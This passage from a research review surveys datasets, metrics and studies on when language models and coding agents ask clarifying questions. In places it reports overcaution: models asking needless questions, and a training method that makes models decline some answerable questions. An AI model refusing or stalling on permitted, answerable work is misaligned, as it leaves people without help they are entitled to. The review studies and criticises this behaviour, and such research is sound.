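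ClariQ extends Qulac to 298 topics and turns the searches into full sentences. It began as a competition, which *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) describes. In one item, the user asks "What is Fickle Creek Farm?" and the system asks whether the user wants the farm's location. The user replies that they want to know where to buy its products.

Each request in ClariQ has a score from 1 to 4 for how much it needs clarification. "What is average charitable donation?" gets a 1, and "I'm looking for information on worm" gets a 4. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) reports agreement of 0.78 between the two annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

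PACIFIC and Abg-CoQA contain questions about a document given to the model, which is a financial table in PACIFIC and a passage of text in Abg-CoQA. One PACIFIC question, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", is ambiguous because the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, count 16% of PACIFIC and 22% of Abg-CoQA as ambiguous. Because most of their questions are clear, both datasets are good for detecting a model that asks too often. Li, Wu and Meng count 79% of AmbigQA as ambiguous, probably because they treat each reading as a separate question.

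### Deleting a fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) takes problems with known solutions and removes a fact needed to solve each one. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many she has left. The model picks from a list of options: ask how many eggs she had, ask how many she ate, or ask nothing.

Formally, a problem consists of variables, rules that connect them, some known values and a target. It is underspecified if the known values and rules don't determine the target. In most QuestBench problems, one more value would be enough to determine it. If there are N variables and s of them would each be enough, someone choosing at random which one to ask about needs an average of (N + 1)/(s + 1) guesses to find one of those s. Janet's problem has three variables (the eggs she had, ate and has left) and s = 1, so the average is two.

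The dataset has four parts: school maths word problems, similar problems written as equations, logic puzzles, and block-stacking planning problems. For the maths, up to three people translated each problem into equations, and a program checked that the equations gave the right answer. Annotators dropped problems with ambiguous wording, then removed one needed value from each of the rest and rewrote the text without it. Some of the block problems need no clarifying question even though a fact is missing, because the shortest plan is the same either way, as with the question about which studio made the Jungle Book film.

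The parts differ a lot in difficulty. A program that searches five steps back from the target finds a right question for every maths problem, but for only 81% of the logic puzzles and 27% of the block problems. The best models of 2024 and early 2025 scored above 90% on the maths and no more than 50% on the other two. Their scores on the logic puzzles were no higher when Li, Kim and Wang counted only puzzles that the model could solve once it had the missing fact. Identifying the missing fact therefore seems to take some skill beyond solving the problem.

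### Comparing the datasets

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) combines seven earlier datasets, including AmbigQA, into 12,134 items. Four of its eight categories cover missing details about a person, a time, a place or something else, as in "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" The others cover words with two meanings, unclear pronouns, examples that fit two different rules, and unfamiliar names. GPT-4 wrote many of the items, and five language experts checked them.

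| Dataset | Source of requests | Size | Labels | Ambiguous or underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Google searches | 14,042 questions | Every answer found, each with a rewritten question | 49% |
| Qulac | Search-engine tests | 198 searches | User aims, clarifying questions, replies | 100% |
| ClariQ | The same tests, as sentences | 298 requests | As Qulac, plus a score from 1 to 4 | 84% |
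| PACIFIC | Questions about financial tables | 17,039 questions | Ambiguous or clear, and the answer | 16% |
| Abg-CoQA | Questions about passages | 8,453 questions | Ambiguous or clear, and the answer | 22% |
| CLAMBER | Seven datasets and GPT-4 | 12,134 requests | Ambiguous or clear, category, clarifying question | 48% |
| QuestBench | Maths, logic and planning problems | 38,882 problems | The right question to ask | 100%, except some block problems |

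The sizes of these datasets are not really comparable. For example, several QuestBench items can come from one maths problem, and Li, Kim and Wang tested models on only 439 of the roughly 30,000 maths items.

### Scoring a model

Several of these papers report an answer F1, but they calculate it in different ways. AmbigQA compares the set of answers a model gives with the stored set. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, recall is the share of the stored answers that the model found, and

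F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model names only Scarlett Johansson as the voice of the snake, giving one of two correct answers, it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. On PACIFIC, F1 instead measures the word overlap between the final answer and the answer key. By that measure, a model that replies "Johansson" when the key has "Scarlett Johansson" also scores 0.67, though its mistake is much smaller.

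Zhang, Knox and Choi adapt the AmbigQA version to conversations by simulating one user for each stored answer. If the model asks a question, each user replies and gets a separate answer. The model gets no credit for answering "Johansson" to the user who meant the 1967 film. A model that doesn't ask may offer as many guesses as there are users.

A model's ask rate is how often it asks a clarifying question. Selectivity is the ask rate on ambiguous requests, where the model should ask, minus the ask rate on clear requests, where it shouldn't. Some papers also report accuracy after the question, which covers only the conversations in which the model asked. That score can overstate the ability of a model that asks rarely and picks easy cases.

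Suppose a test has 100 requests, 20 of them ambiguous, and every model gets 90% of the clear requests right whether or not it asks a clarifying question. On the ambiguous requests, a model gets 90% right if it asks and 40% if it guesses.

| Model | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear | Selectivity | Right answers | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 0 | 90 | 100 |
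| Never asks | 0% | 0% | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Asks selectively | 80% | 10% | 70 points | 88 | 24 |

The model that always asks gets the most right answers and never misses an ambiguous request, but it also asks 80 unnecessary questions, and its selectivity is no better than that of a model that never asks. If each question subtracts a tenth of the value of a right answer, its total falls from 90 to 80, the same as the model that never asks, while the selective model keeps 85.6. A dataset with only ambiguous requests, such as Qulac, couldn't reveal unnecessary questions. PACIFIC has the opposite weakness if it is scored simply by how often a model chooses correctly between asking and answering, because a model that never asks would be right 84% of the time.

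Real models can do worse than the invented ones, because a bad question can make the answer worse. On PACIFIC, Li, Wu and Meng prompted a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to ask a question every time, using a fixed template. Its F1 was 0.177, compared with 0.312 when it answered directly. With another prompt, which let it reason before choosing whether to ask, its F1 rose to 0.481. Its selectivity was negative, since it asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. The reasoning may have improved the answers even though the model asked at the wrong times.

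CLAMBER reports accuracy at labelling requests as ambiguous or clear, along with an F1 averaged over the two labels. On requests with unclear pronouns, Llama 2 70B scored 50% accuracy and 33.3% F1 in three of the four prompting set-ups, the same scores a model would get on a balanced test by giving every item the same label.

Other scores rate the question itself. Qulac adds the question and the user's reply to the original search and measures whether the results improve. The top result was relevant 18% of the time for the original search, 38% after the best available question and 15% after the worst. But this kind of score can reward lucky guesses. In an example from ConvAI3, a user types "Zurich zoo" and the system asks whether they want to know how many elephants the zoo has. The user does want to know this, but few people would find the question natural. The competition therefore had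 people rate naturalness separately from relevance.

### Mistakes in the labels

Annotators miss some of the ways a question can be read. When two workers separately listed the answers to AmbigQA's development questions, their lists matched with an F1 of only 60.8%. Checking helped. In a sample of 50 checked questions, the workers' answers matched the researchers' own with an F1 of 89%. When both workers and the checker miss a reading, the dataset labels an ambiguous question as clear, and a model that rightly asks for clarification appears to be asking unnecessarily.

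Annotators also add readings that a question doesn't have. Tang and colleagues give the example "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", which AmbigQA treats as ambiguous, with different answers for 2014, 2016 and 2017, although "latest" has only one answer at any given time. The mistake probably comes from the annotators' instructions to rewrite time-dependent questions for up to three recent events. In a sample of 100 AmbigQA items, 13 were time-dependent. Another 3 combined two questions, such as when and where the Winter Olympics began, and Tang and colleagues consider these unambiguous too.

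Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* that having different answers doesn't make a question ambiguous. "Where is the Colosseum?" can be correctly answered with Rome, Italy or Europe. They count a question as ambiguous only if two valid answers can't both be true under one reading, as with Tbilisi and Atlanta for "What is the capital of Georgia?" By this standard, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods flagged as ambiguous are clear. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its answers are a peak, a state and a country.

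This standard works well for short factual questions, but it conflicts with Su and Cardie's category of scope ambiguity, which covers this kind of question. It also leaves out many requests where asking would help. "How should I organize my desk?" counts as clear because different suggestions can all be good. The same reasoning would make "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" clear. But CLAMBER labels it ambiguous because it omits her tastes, and knowing them would surely improve the suggestions.

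Requests written for a dataset can be odd. CLAMBER includes "What are some common symptoms of someone who is moped?", and the stored clarifying question is whether the user means a gloomy person or a motorbike. In another item, Matthew buys Joshua a pizza "after he asked for more food", and the model has to say who asked. CLAMBER labels this item ambiguous, but most readers would probably say Joshua. Two of the paper's authors checked 400 items and found that 92.4% of the labels were correct by their own definitions.

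CLAMBER also counts a question about an invented species as ambiguous because no model can recognize the name. Asking the user what the name means might help if the user misspelled it. Otherwise the model lacks the information to answer, and the right response is to tell the user that.

ClariQ's labels for how much a request needs clarification reflect the systems of their time. The dataset rates "What is von Willebrand disease?" 3 out of 4, which is reasonable if the system can return only one web page and the user might want symptoms or treatments. A chat model can cover both in a few paragraphs, so it has less need to ask.

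Deleting a fact produces the most reliable labels, since a program can check that the fact is necessary. But nobody who wanted to know how many eggs Janet has would leave out how many she started with. People tend to omit things that they think are obvious or don't realise matter, such as the dog's weight in the prednisone question, and these omissions are harder to notice than a fact missing from a maths problem. QuestBench's list of options is also a hint that the model may need to ask. A high score on its maths problems is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice what a real user has left out.

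### Ambiguity for a particular model

All these labels describe what people can find with time and a search engine. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that what is ambiguous to a language model often differs from what is ambiguous to people. Tang and colleagues estimate what is ambiguous to each model with CircleClar, the list, rewrite and re-answer check described earlier. A candidate answer stays in the model's set if the model gives it again in at least six of ten attempts.

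Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 96 ambiguous database requests and a corrected set of 100 questions, nearly all from AmbigQA. They had corrected this last set by removing false readings and adding missing ones. To find out which answers each model could give, they had it answer each rewritten question in the data ten times and required nine matching answers.

Stronger models could give more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of giving all of them. CircleClar recovered the models' answer sets better than the alternatives in seven of twelve model-dataset combinations. On the corrected questions, its F1 with GPT-5.4-mini was 74%, against 64% for the best alternative. With GPT-5.5, its F1 was 69%, behind an older method at 78%, though that method used a threshold tuned for each model and dataset. Larger models make fewer false suggestions,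 so checking each suggestion helps them less.

With GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored only 49% on the original AmbigQA labels. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to annotation errors, which is plausible given the iPhone question. But they also chose the corrected questions for being clearly ambiguous, so those questions may be easier.

A question was labelled as ambiguous for a model if the model could give at least two valid answers. Most existing methods of detecting ambiguity did little better than chance on these labels, although earlier studies had found that they worked well on ordinary ones. The size of CircleClar's answer set was the best predictor overall. It was also usually the best guide to what a model should do, under a rule that the model should abstain if the set is empty, answer if it contains one answer, and ask if it contains two or more. Explaining the rule to the model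 in a prompt, without building the set, made little difference.

The rule may serve users poorly. A model may know that there are two Jungle Book films but know the cast of only the 2016 one. Its set then contains one answer, so under the rule it answers "Scarlett Johansson", and a user who meant the 1967 film gets the wrong name. It would be much better for the model to state that it is assuming the 2016 film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their sets leave out readings a model can recognise but not answer. The check also won't catch a factual error that the model repeats ten times out of ten.

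Ordinary labels are therefore better for judging whether a reply served the user. Model-specific labels are more useful for finding out why a model didn't ask, because they distinguish a model that could have given both answers from a model that could give only one.

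## How often chat models ask, and whether they notice ambiguity

To ask a useful clarifying question, a model has to notice that a request is ambiguous and then ask instead of answering, and it can fail at either step. For example, when asked who voices Kaa in The Jungle Book, a model might not notice that there is more than one film, or it might notice and answer "Scarlett Johansson" anyway. These failures need different fixes. Researchers can tell them apart by having the model both answer a question and judge whether it is ambiguous, or by comparing the model's reasoning with its reply.

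### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which the dataset labels 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. In one run, the models answered the questions as usual, and a small OpenAI model checked their replies for answers, refusals and clarifying questions. In a separate run, each model received a definition of ambiguity and had to say whether each question met it.

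| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Ask rate: ambiguous questions | Ask rate: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
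| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60 and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked a clarifying question about more than 5% of them. Seven answered more than 95% of them, and the lowest figure was 86%. The models almost never refused. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is widest for GPT-4o, which recognised four in five ambiguous questions and asked about roughly three of the 575.

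Most of the models also called about half or more of the clear questions ambiguous, as the second column shows, which makes their recognition rates less impressive. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones ambiguous, so it barely distinguished between them. The difference averages about 12 percentage points across the ten models and reaches 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's title, *Knowing but Not Showing*, therefore overstates how well the models detect ambiguity.

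Mistakes in the dataset may explain some of the false alarms, since AmbigQA's annotators missed some readings. They can't easily explain all of them, because GPT-4o also called 65% of the rewritten, single-answer questions ambiguous. The prompt probably encouraged this by counting as ambiguous any question that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which covers most short questions.

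Claude 3.5 Haiku asked clarifying questions most often, but it asked them slightly more often when the user's question was clear than when it was ambiguous, so its selectivity was negative. Training it only to ask more often would mostly add unnecessary questions.

Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, since many assistants search for relevant pages before they answer. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ask rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Haiku's halved, but it nearly stopped asking about clear questions, so a larger share of its requests for clarification were about ambiguous ones.

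Su and Cardie suspect that the models take the passages as a sign that a question is answerable, without checking whether the passages support other readings of it. The models' judgements of ambiguity only partly fit this explanation. When given passages, nine of the ten models got better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. But nine also got worse at telling ambiguous questions from their rewritten versions, and GPT-4o mini called 48% of both the ambiguous questions and the rewritten ones ambiguous. Perhaps a passage about several films makes any question about them look ambiguous, even one that names the film.

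Models also gave different reasons than people did for calling a question ambiguous. They cited identity more often, such as a name shared by two people. They were much less likely to cite scope, or how broad an answer to give, which people mentioned often.

The exact ask rates are uncertain because the labelling model was inconsistent. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions and a clarifying question in 0.3%, so it should have classed about 99% as answers with no question, but it classed only 91.7% that way. Errors of this size could change the order of the models, but they can't account for a gap between 5% and 70%. The models are also old. The newest, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025.

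### Reasoning models that notice a missing fact

Su and Cardie prompted their models to look for ambiguity. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they reply, so researchers can also see whether the models notice a problem unprompted. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, using underspecified questions about mathematics, science, history and medicine. In one, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The model is asked how many slices are left, but isn't told how many there were at the start.

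A language model labelled whether each piece of reasoning noted that something was missing and whether the final reply abstained, for example by asking a clarifying question. Its labels matched human annotators' labels about 96% of the time in both tasks.

Gu and colleagues first compared several models they call frontier, which did well on complete questions but abstained on 18.6 to 41.4% of underspecified ones. The lower figure is also the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model that few people would call frontier. Gu and colleagues then tried three remedies on that model and on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

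| Method | DeepSeek: noticed | DeepSeek: abstained | Qwen3: noticed | Qwen3: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Prompt to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

Without any remedy, each model noticed the missing information about half the time and abstained in only about two-fifths of those cases. This is stronger evidence than Su and Cardie's that models can notice a problem without acting on it, because the doubt came up while the model was trying to answer.

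The plain reinforcement learning rewarded a model for abstaining on underspecified questions and for answering complete ones correctly, and penalised it for abstaining on complete ones. After this training, the DeepSeek model abstained in 81% of the cases where it noticed a problem, up from 41%. Qwen3 went from 40% to 92%, although the second figure would be nearer 82% if calculated with the detection rate in the paper's text, which is higher than the one in its table. These results are not evidence in favour of RLVR in general, because ordinary RLVR usually has an answer key for every problem.

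Prompting the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information, and to say so if it didn't, worked about as well as the training. Much of the failure to abstain is therefore default behavior that a sentence or two of instruction can change.

Judge-Then-Solve requires the model to first write a verdict on whether the question is answerable, and to stop there if the verdict is no. The model trains on about 1,100 examples of this format, then goes through reinforcement learning that also rewards replies for matching the verdict. This almost closed the gap between noticing a problem and abstaining, but Qwen3 still missed the problem in 27% of cases, so failing to notice became its main weakness. The method also made the models too cautious. They declined 8% and 5% of the answerable questions, and the DeepSeek model's share of correct answers fell from 92% to 87%.

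Abstaining isn't always the best reply to these questions. One asks how likely it is that three points are all within a circle's radius of one another, but doesn't specify how the points were chosen. The untrained model assumed the usual textbook setup and solved the problem. Most people would be happy with that answer if it stated the assumption, but the scoring counts any such answer as a failure. Abstaining is much easier to justify when the missing fact is a patient's medication.

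### Giving models an explicit choice

GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 0.3% of ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's study, but on 78% of ambiguous requests in *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The requests were different, but the prompt probably explains most of the gap. Luo and colleagues told the model to choose between answering and asking, and to start its reply with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". Their benchmark therefore tests how well a model judges when to ask, and gives little evidence of how often it would ask on its own.

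The benchmark has 1,020 ambiguous requests, nearly all written by language models, and continues each one with six kinds of simulated user, who differ in how they reply to a clarifying question. When asked for details about a three-day trip, for example, the precise user says Kyoto, 12 to 14 March, about $800, and temples. The vague user says "Somewhere in Japan in early spring." Another user changes the subject, a fourth gives contradictory answers, and a fifth gets a fact wrong, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Kyoto. The last refuses to elaborate and says anything is fine. The model should answer the precise and refusing users and keep questioning the other four.

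This table converts some of the accuracy scores into ask rates. The "unclear reply" column averages the four users who need another question.

| Model | First request | After an unclear reply | After a precise reply | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 81% | 31% | 59% |
| o3 | 72% | 68% | 44% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 94% | 63% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 93% | 51% | 86% |
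| Qwen2.5-72B | 79% | 74% | 6% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 45% | 3% | 27% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to ask too little. This is true of the small Qwen model, but Claude and Gemini ask too much. Claude asked another question after 63% of precise replies, and Gemini did so after 86% of refusals, when the user had just declined to answer. Some of the extra questions may have been fair, because a precise reply can still leave out a fact the request needs, and the benchmark doesn't list those facts. Qwen2.5-72B was the most selective, asking 50 percentage points more often after unclear replies than after precise replies or refusals, compared with 24 points for Gemini.

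The paper also reports that accuracy falls as conversations get longer, from an average of 77% on the first turn to 49% on the third. The scoring seems to cause much of this drop. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.4% on the first turn and averaged 71.2% across the six kinds of user on the second, but its reported second-turn score is 38.0%, the product of the two. The other models' scores fit the same pattern, so a mistake on the first turn apparently counts against every later turn. If so, Gemini was right on about 96% of the third turns it reached without a mistake and Qwen2.5-7B on about 54%, which suggests that small models do get worse in longer conversations but the best ones hardly do.

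Models asked clarifying questions about some kinds of request far more often than others. When the goal was vague, as in "Help me write a report", they asked 96% of the time on average. When the scope was unclear, as in "Tell me about quantum computing", they asked 54% of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 27% of the time. Asking less often about scope may be good judgement, since a short overview is a sensible reply and the user can ask for more.

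Reasoning gave no clear advantage. OpenAI's o3 was less accurate overall than GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. A system called ClarifyAgent helped more, raising Qwen2.5-7B's second-turn accuracy from 58% to 88%. It extracts the facts, guesses what kind of user is replying, tracks what is missing, and then chooses. But it sorts users into the same six kinds that Luo and colleagues used to build the benchmark, an advantage it wouldn't have with real people.

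### How often people ask

A low rate of clarifying questions means little without a human baseline, and people don't ask them very often either. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations each from online emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write a replacement. Clarifying questions made up 3.1% of the supporters' messages, 3.8% of the teachers' and 0.3% of the persuaders'. For GPT-3.5, they made up 0.6% of messages in the lessons and none in the other two settings.

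GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did, in roughly 12% of messages, but it seldom used them to check what a student meant. When it did ask for clarification, it almost never did so at the same points as the teachers. These results are for models from 2023 and are mainly of historical interest.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a later study of real chats, reports that models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification, doing so in 2% of their turns compared with 6% for users. But this compares assistants with the people they were assisting. In MultiWOZ, a set of conversations also included in the study, people playing the assistant asked in 2% of their turns too. These figures are rough, because the model that labelled the turns was only moderately accurate on clarifications, and the test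 of its accuracy contained just seven of them.

People may also ask about different things. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a building task in Minecraft, a game with a world made of blocks. An architect who can see the target structure instructs a builder who can't. The builders and architects asked 182 clarifying questions, about 3% of all utterances, and 77% of the conversations contained at least one.

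Few of those questions concerned unclear references. Madge and colleagues identified 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the previous one", and found that only one came close to being the subject of a later clarifying question. Builders guessed at the meaning of ambiguous instructions, but when an instruction was underspecified, they asked for the missing fact with questions such as "what color blocks ?"

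Guessing usually made sense. Many unclear references were in remarks like "that's perfect", where it didn't matter what "that" meant. A misplaced block is also easy to remove, and builders often placed a block and then asked "like that?" The architect could see a mistake immediately, whereas someone asking who voiced the snake would not immediately notice a wrong answer.

Guessing sometimes went badly, though. When one architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the builder misunderstood and had to redo a lot of work. A language model given the same instruction asked whether to mirror the blocks. Across 16 unclear references to physical objects, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question in five cases and the human builders in none. However, the models' prompt required them to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the builders had no such requirement.

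Madge and colleagues attribute the models' questions partly to reasoning, but the evidence is weak. They count Llama 3.2 among the reasoning models, and it asked 278 questions, compared with 276 for the older Llama 2. More convincingly, prompting Llama 2 to think step by step raised its total to as many as 327.

### Misunderstandings in real conversations

If human assistants and models ask clarifying questions about equally often, the better measure is how often users have to correct them. In *Navigating Rifts*, users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models, compared with 3% of their turns with human assistants. The tasks differed, so models may have faced harder requests. Failures also tended to repeat in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, where 12% of first turns showed signs of a failed exchange, compared with 30% of turns that followed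 one.

Instead of asking a question, the models often gave more than the user had requested. Shaikh and colleagues classified 45% of the models' turns this way, compared with 5% of human assistants' turns.

The same study includes RIFTS, a test made from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. To build it, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model to predict from a user's first message what the user would do next. They kept the messages for which its predictions were correct and most confident. If the model predicted that the user would have to correct the assistant or ask what it meant, the right response in the test is a clarifying question.

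On average, the seven models tested asked a clarifying question in only 2 to 3% of the cases that called for one. The best was o3-mini, at 4% when the user was likely to correct it and 8% when the user was likely to ask what it meant. When no question was needed, the models correctly didn't ask one 96% of the time. But some of the labels are hard to defend. A reply to "What causes tailbone pain?" can start with a list of common causes, whereas "I need to remove a heart" certainly calls for a question. The predictor was also weak, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

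An instruction made a large difference here too. Shaikh and colleagues used a version of the predictor to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B to ask a clarifying or follow-up question. With this help, Llama's overall accuracy was 54%, against an average of 23% for the unaided models. Some of that gain is circular, because the researchers used similar predictors to choose the test messages.

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had a language model label the conversations and shared only grouped results. Most users began with vague, high-level goals. About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, defined as anything that slowed the user's progress.

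In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, the user had left something out and the model had then misunderstood. In another 18.8%, the user's omission was the main cause. Together, these make up about 30% of all the conversations. Shao and colleagues also count repeated rounds of clarification as friction, so not all of these are cases where Claude should have asked and didn't. The labels may also be unreliable, because the researchers revised each labelling prompt only until it got the same ten conversations right, which is little evidence of its accuracy on others.

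Users usually tried to fix the problem themselves. In about half of the conversations with friction, they corrected the model or supplied what was missing, and 62% of those attempts ended productively. Rephrasing the request worked less well. The user often had to work out what the model had misunderstood, which a clarifying question or a stated assumption could have revealed at the start.

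## Agents given incomplete instructions

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by searching, editing files or using other software. It can build on a wrong guess for dozens of steps, some of which can't be undone. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example instruction "Use the latest dataset." If the agent picks the wrong dataset, everything it calculates from that data is wrong too.

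An agent can often find missing information itself. It can check the dates on datasets, or look up a dog's weight in the vet's records instead of asking the owner. Asking is also more disruptive than in a chat, because the user has probably moved on to other work and the agent may have to wait for a reply. A good agent would therefore look first and ask only about what it can't find, preferably before it does anything that depends on the answer.

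### Coding tasks with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse coding agents perform when a request leaves out details, and how much of that loss they recover by asking questions. It used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. Human annotators had judged all 500 complete enough to act on. The agent edits the project's code, and tests determine whether it has solved the problem.

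GPT-4o replaced each report with a summary that conveyed the general problem but was meant to be too vague to work from in solving it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of a report's words, and they dropped most code and error messages. One summary says that a method fails on a certain kind of input but doesn't name the method.

The agents worked under three conditions. In the full condition, they received the original report and the developers' discussion of it. In the hidden condition, they received only the summary and couldn't ask questions. In the interactive condition, they received the summary and had to question a simulated user, which had the original report, the discussion and a list of the files to change. They could contact the user up to three times and ask several questions each time.

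Every model solved significantly more problems in the interactive condition than in the hidden one, with relative gains of up to 74%, and significantly more in the full condition than in the interactive one.

| Model | Solved in the interactive condition | As a share of the full condition | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder | 46% | not given | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 61% | 4.0 |
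| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | up to 80% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 27% | up to 80% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | about 7% | 59% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | 54% | 2.6 |

These figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 69% of the problems with the full report and Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 50%. The newer model was much better with complete instructions but barely better when it had to ask for the details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that newer models' training doesn't prepare them to use what a user tells them. Alternatively, three exchanges may be too few to recover everything in a long report, which would hold back a strong model more than a weak one.

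The hidden scores may be too high, which would make asking questions look less useful than it is. Qwen 3 Coder solved one problem by using its knowledge of technical standards to work out how the software should treat two-digit years. The models may also have seen some solutions in training, because SWE-Bench is public.

### Whether coding agents ask

In the interactive condition, the prompt required agents to ask questions, because otherwise they went ahead on most problems without asking. To test when agents would choose to ask, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave them either the original report or the summary and made questions optional. The mildest of three prompts told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, while the strongest told it that success depended on having all the relevant details.

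| Model | Mild prompt: summary | Mild prompt: full report | Strong prompt: summary | Strong prompt: full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 was by far the most selective, asking about summaries 79 percentage points more often than about complete reports. Llama asked more when encouraged to, but it asked about complete reports as often as about summaries. Qwen 3 Coder never asked when asking was optional, but it asked the most questions when asking was required. DeepSeek-V2 asked far less under the strong prompt than under the mild one, for no obvious reason.

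The experiment counted only questions asked in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that spent longer reading the code before asking would count as not asking. The summaries were also unusually bare. Real incomplete reports more often include error messages and code snippets, so agents would probably find them harder to tell from complete ones.

### Facts the agent can find for itself

When the Claude Sonnet models asked questions, they usually explored the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder and DeepSeek-V2 asked immediately, including about details they could have looked up. Qwen asked 50% more questions than Claude Sonnet 4 but got only slightly more information. Sometimes it asked which files to change, got an answer, and then searched the code for them anyway.

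Pu and colleagues tried to separate the gaps that an agent can fill from those that it can't. They began with complete tasks from three benchmarks: office work in a simulated company, coding, and the use of software tools. A language model marked the pieces of information in each task, rated how critical and how guessable each was, and ranked them by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Then they deleted one or two pieces and had agents attempt the task several times. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some succeeded and others failed, and benign if all succeeded. They also removed cases where the deletion had produced a different but valid task. For example, "Find me all users" is a clear request even if the original specified users aged 18 to 34.

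The final set has 285 tasks, of which 121 have outcome-critical gaps, 94 have divergent gaps and 70 have benign gaps. These labels are more useful than a person's opinion of whether a request is vague, because they show whether the gap affects the outcome. But they depend on the agents tested, and a better agent might find a fact that today's agents can't. Pu and colleagues also chose the proportions, so they don't show how common each kind of gap is in real requests.

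They then gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows success rates without and with the tool, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tool use: ask rate | Tool use: success | Coding: ask rate | Coding: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | not tested | not tested |
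| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
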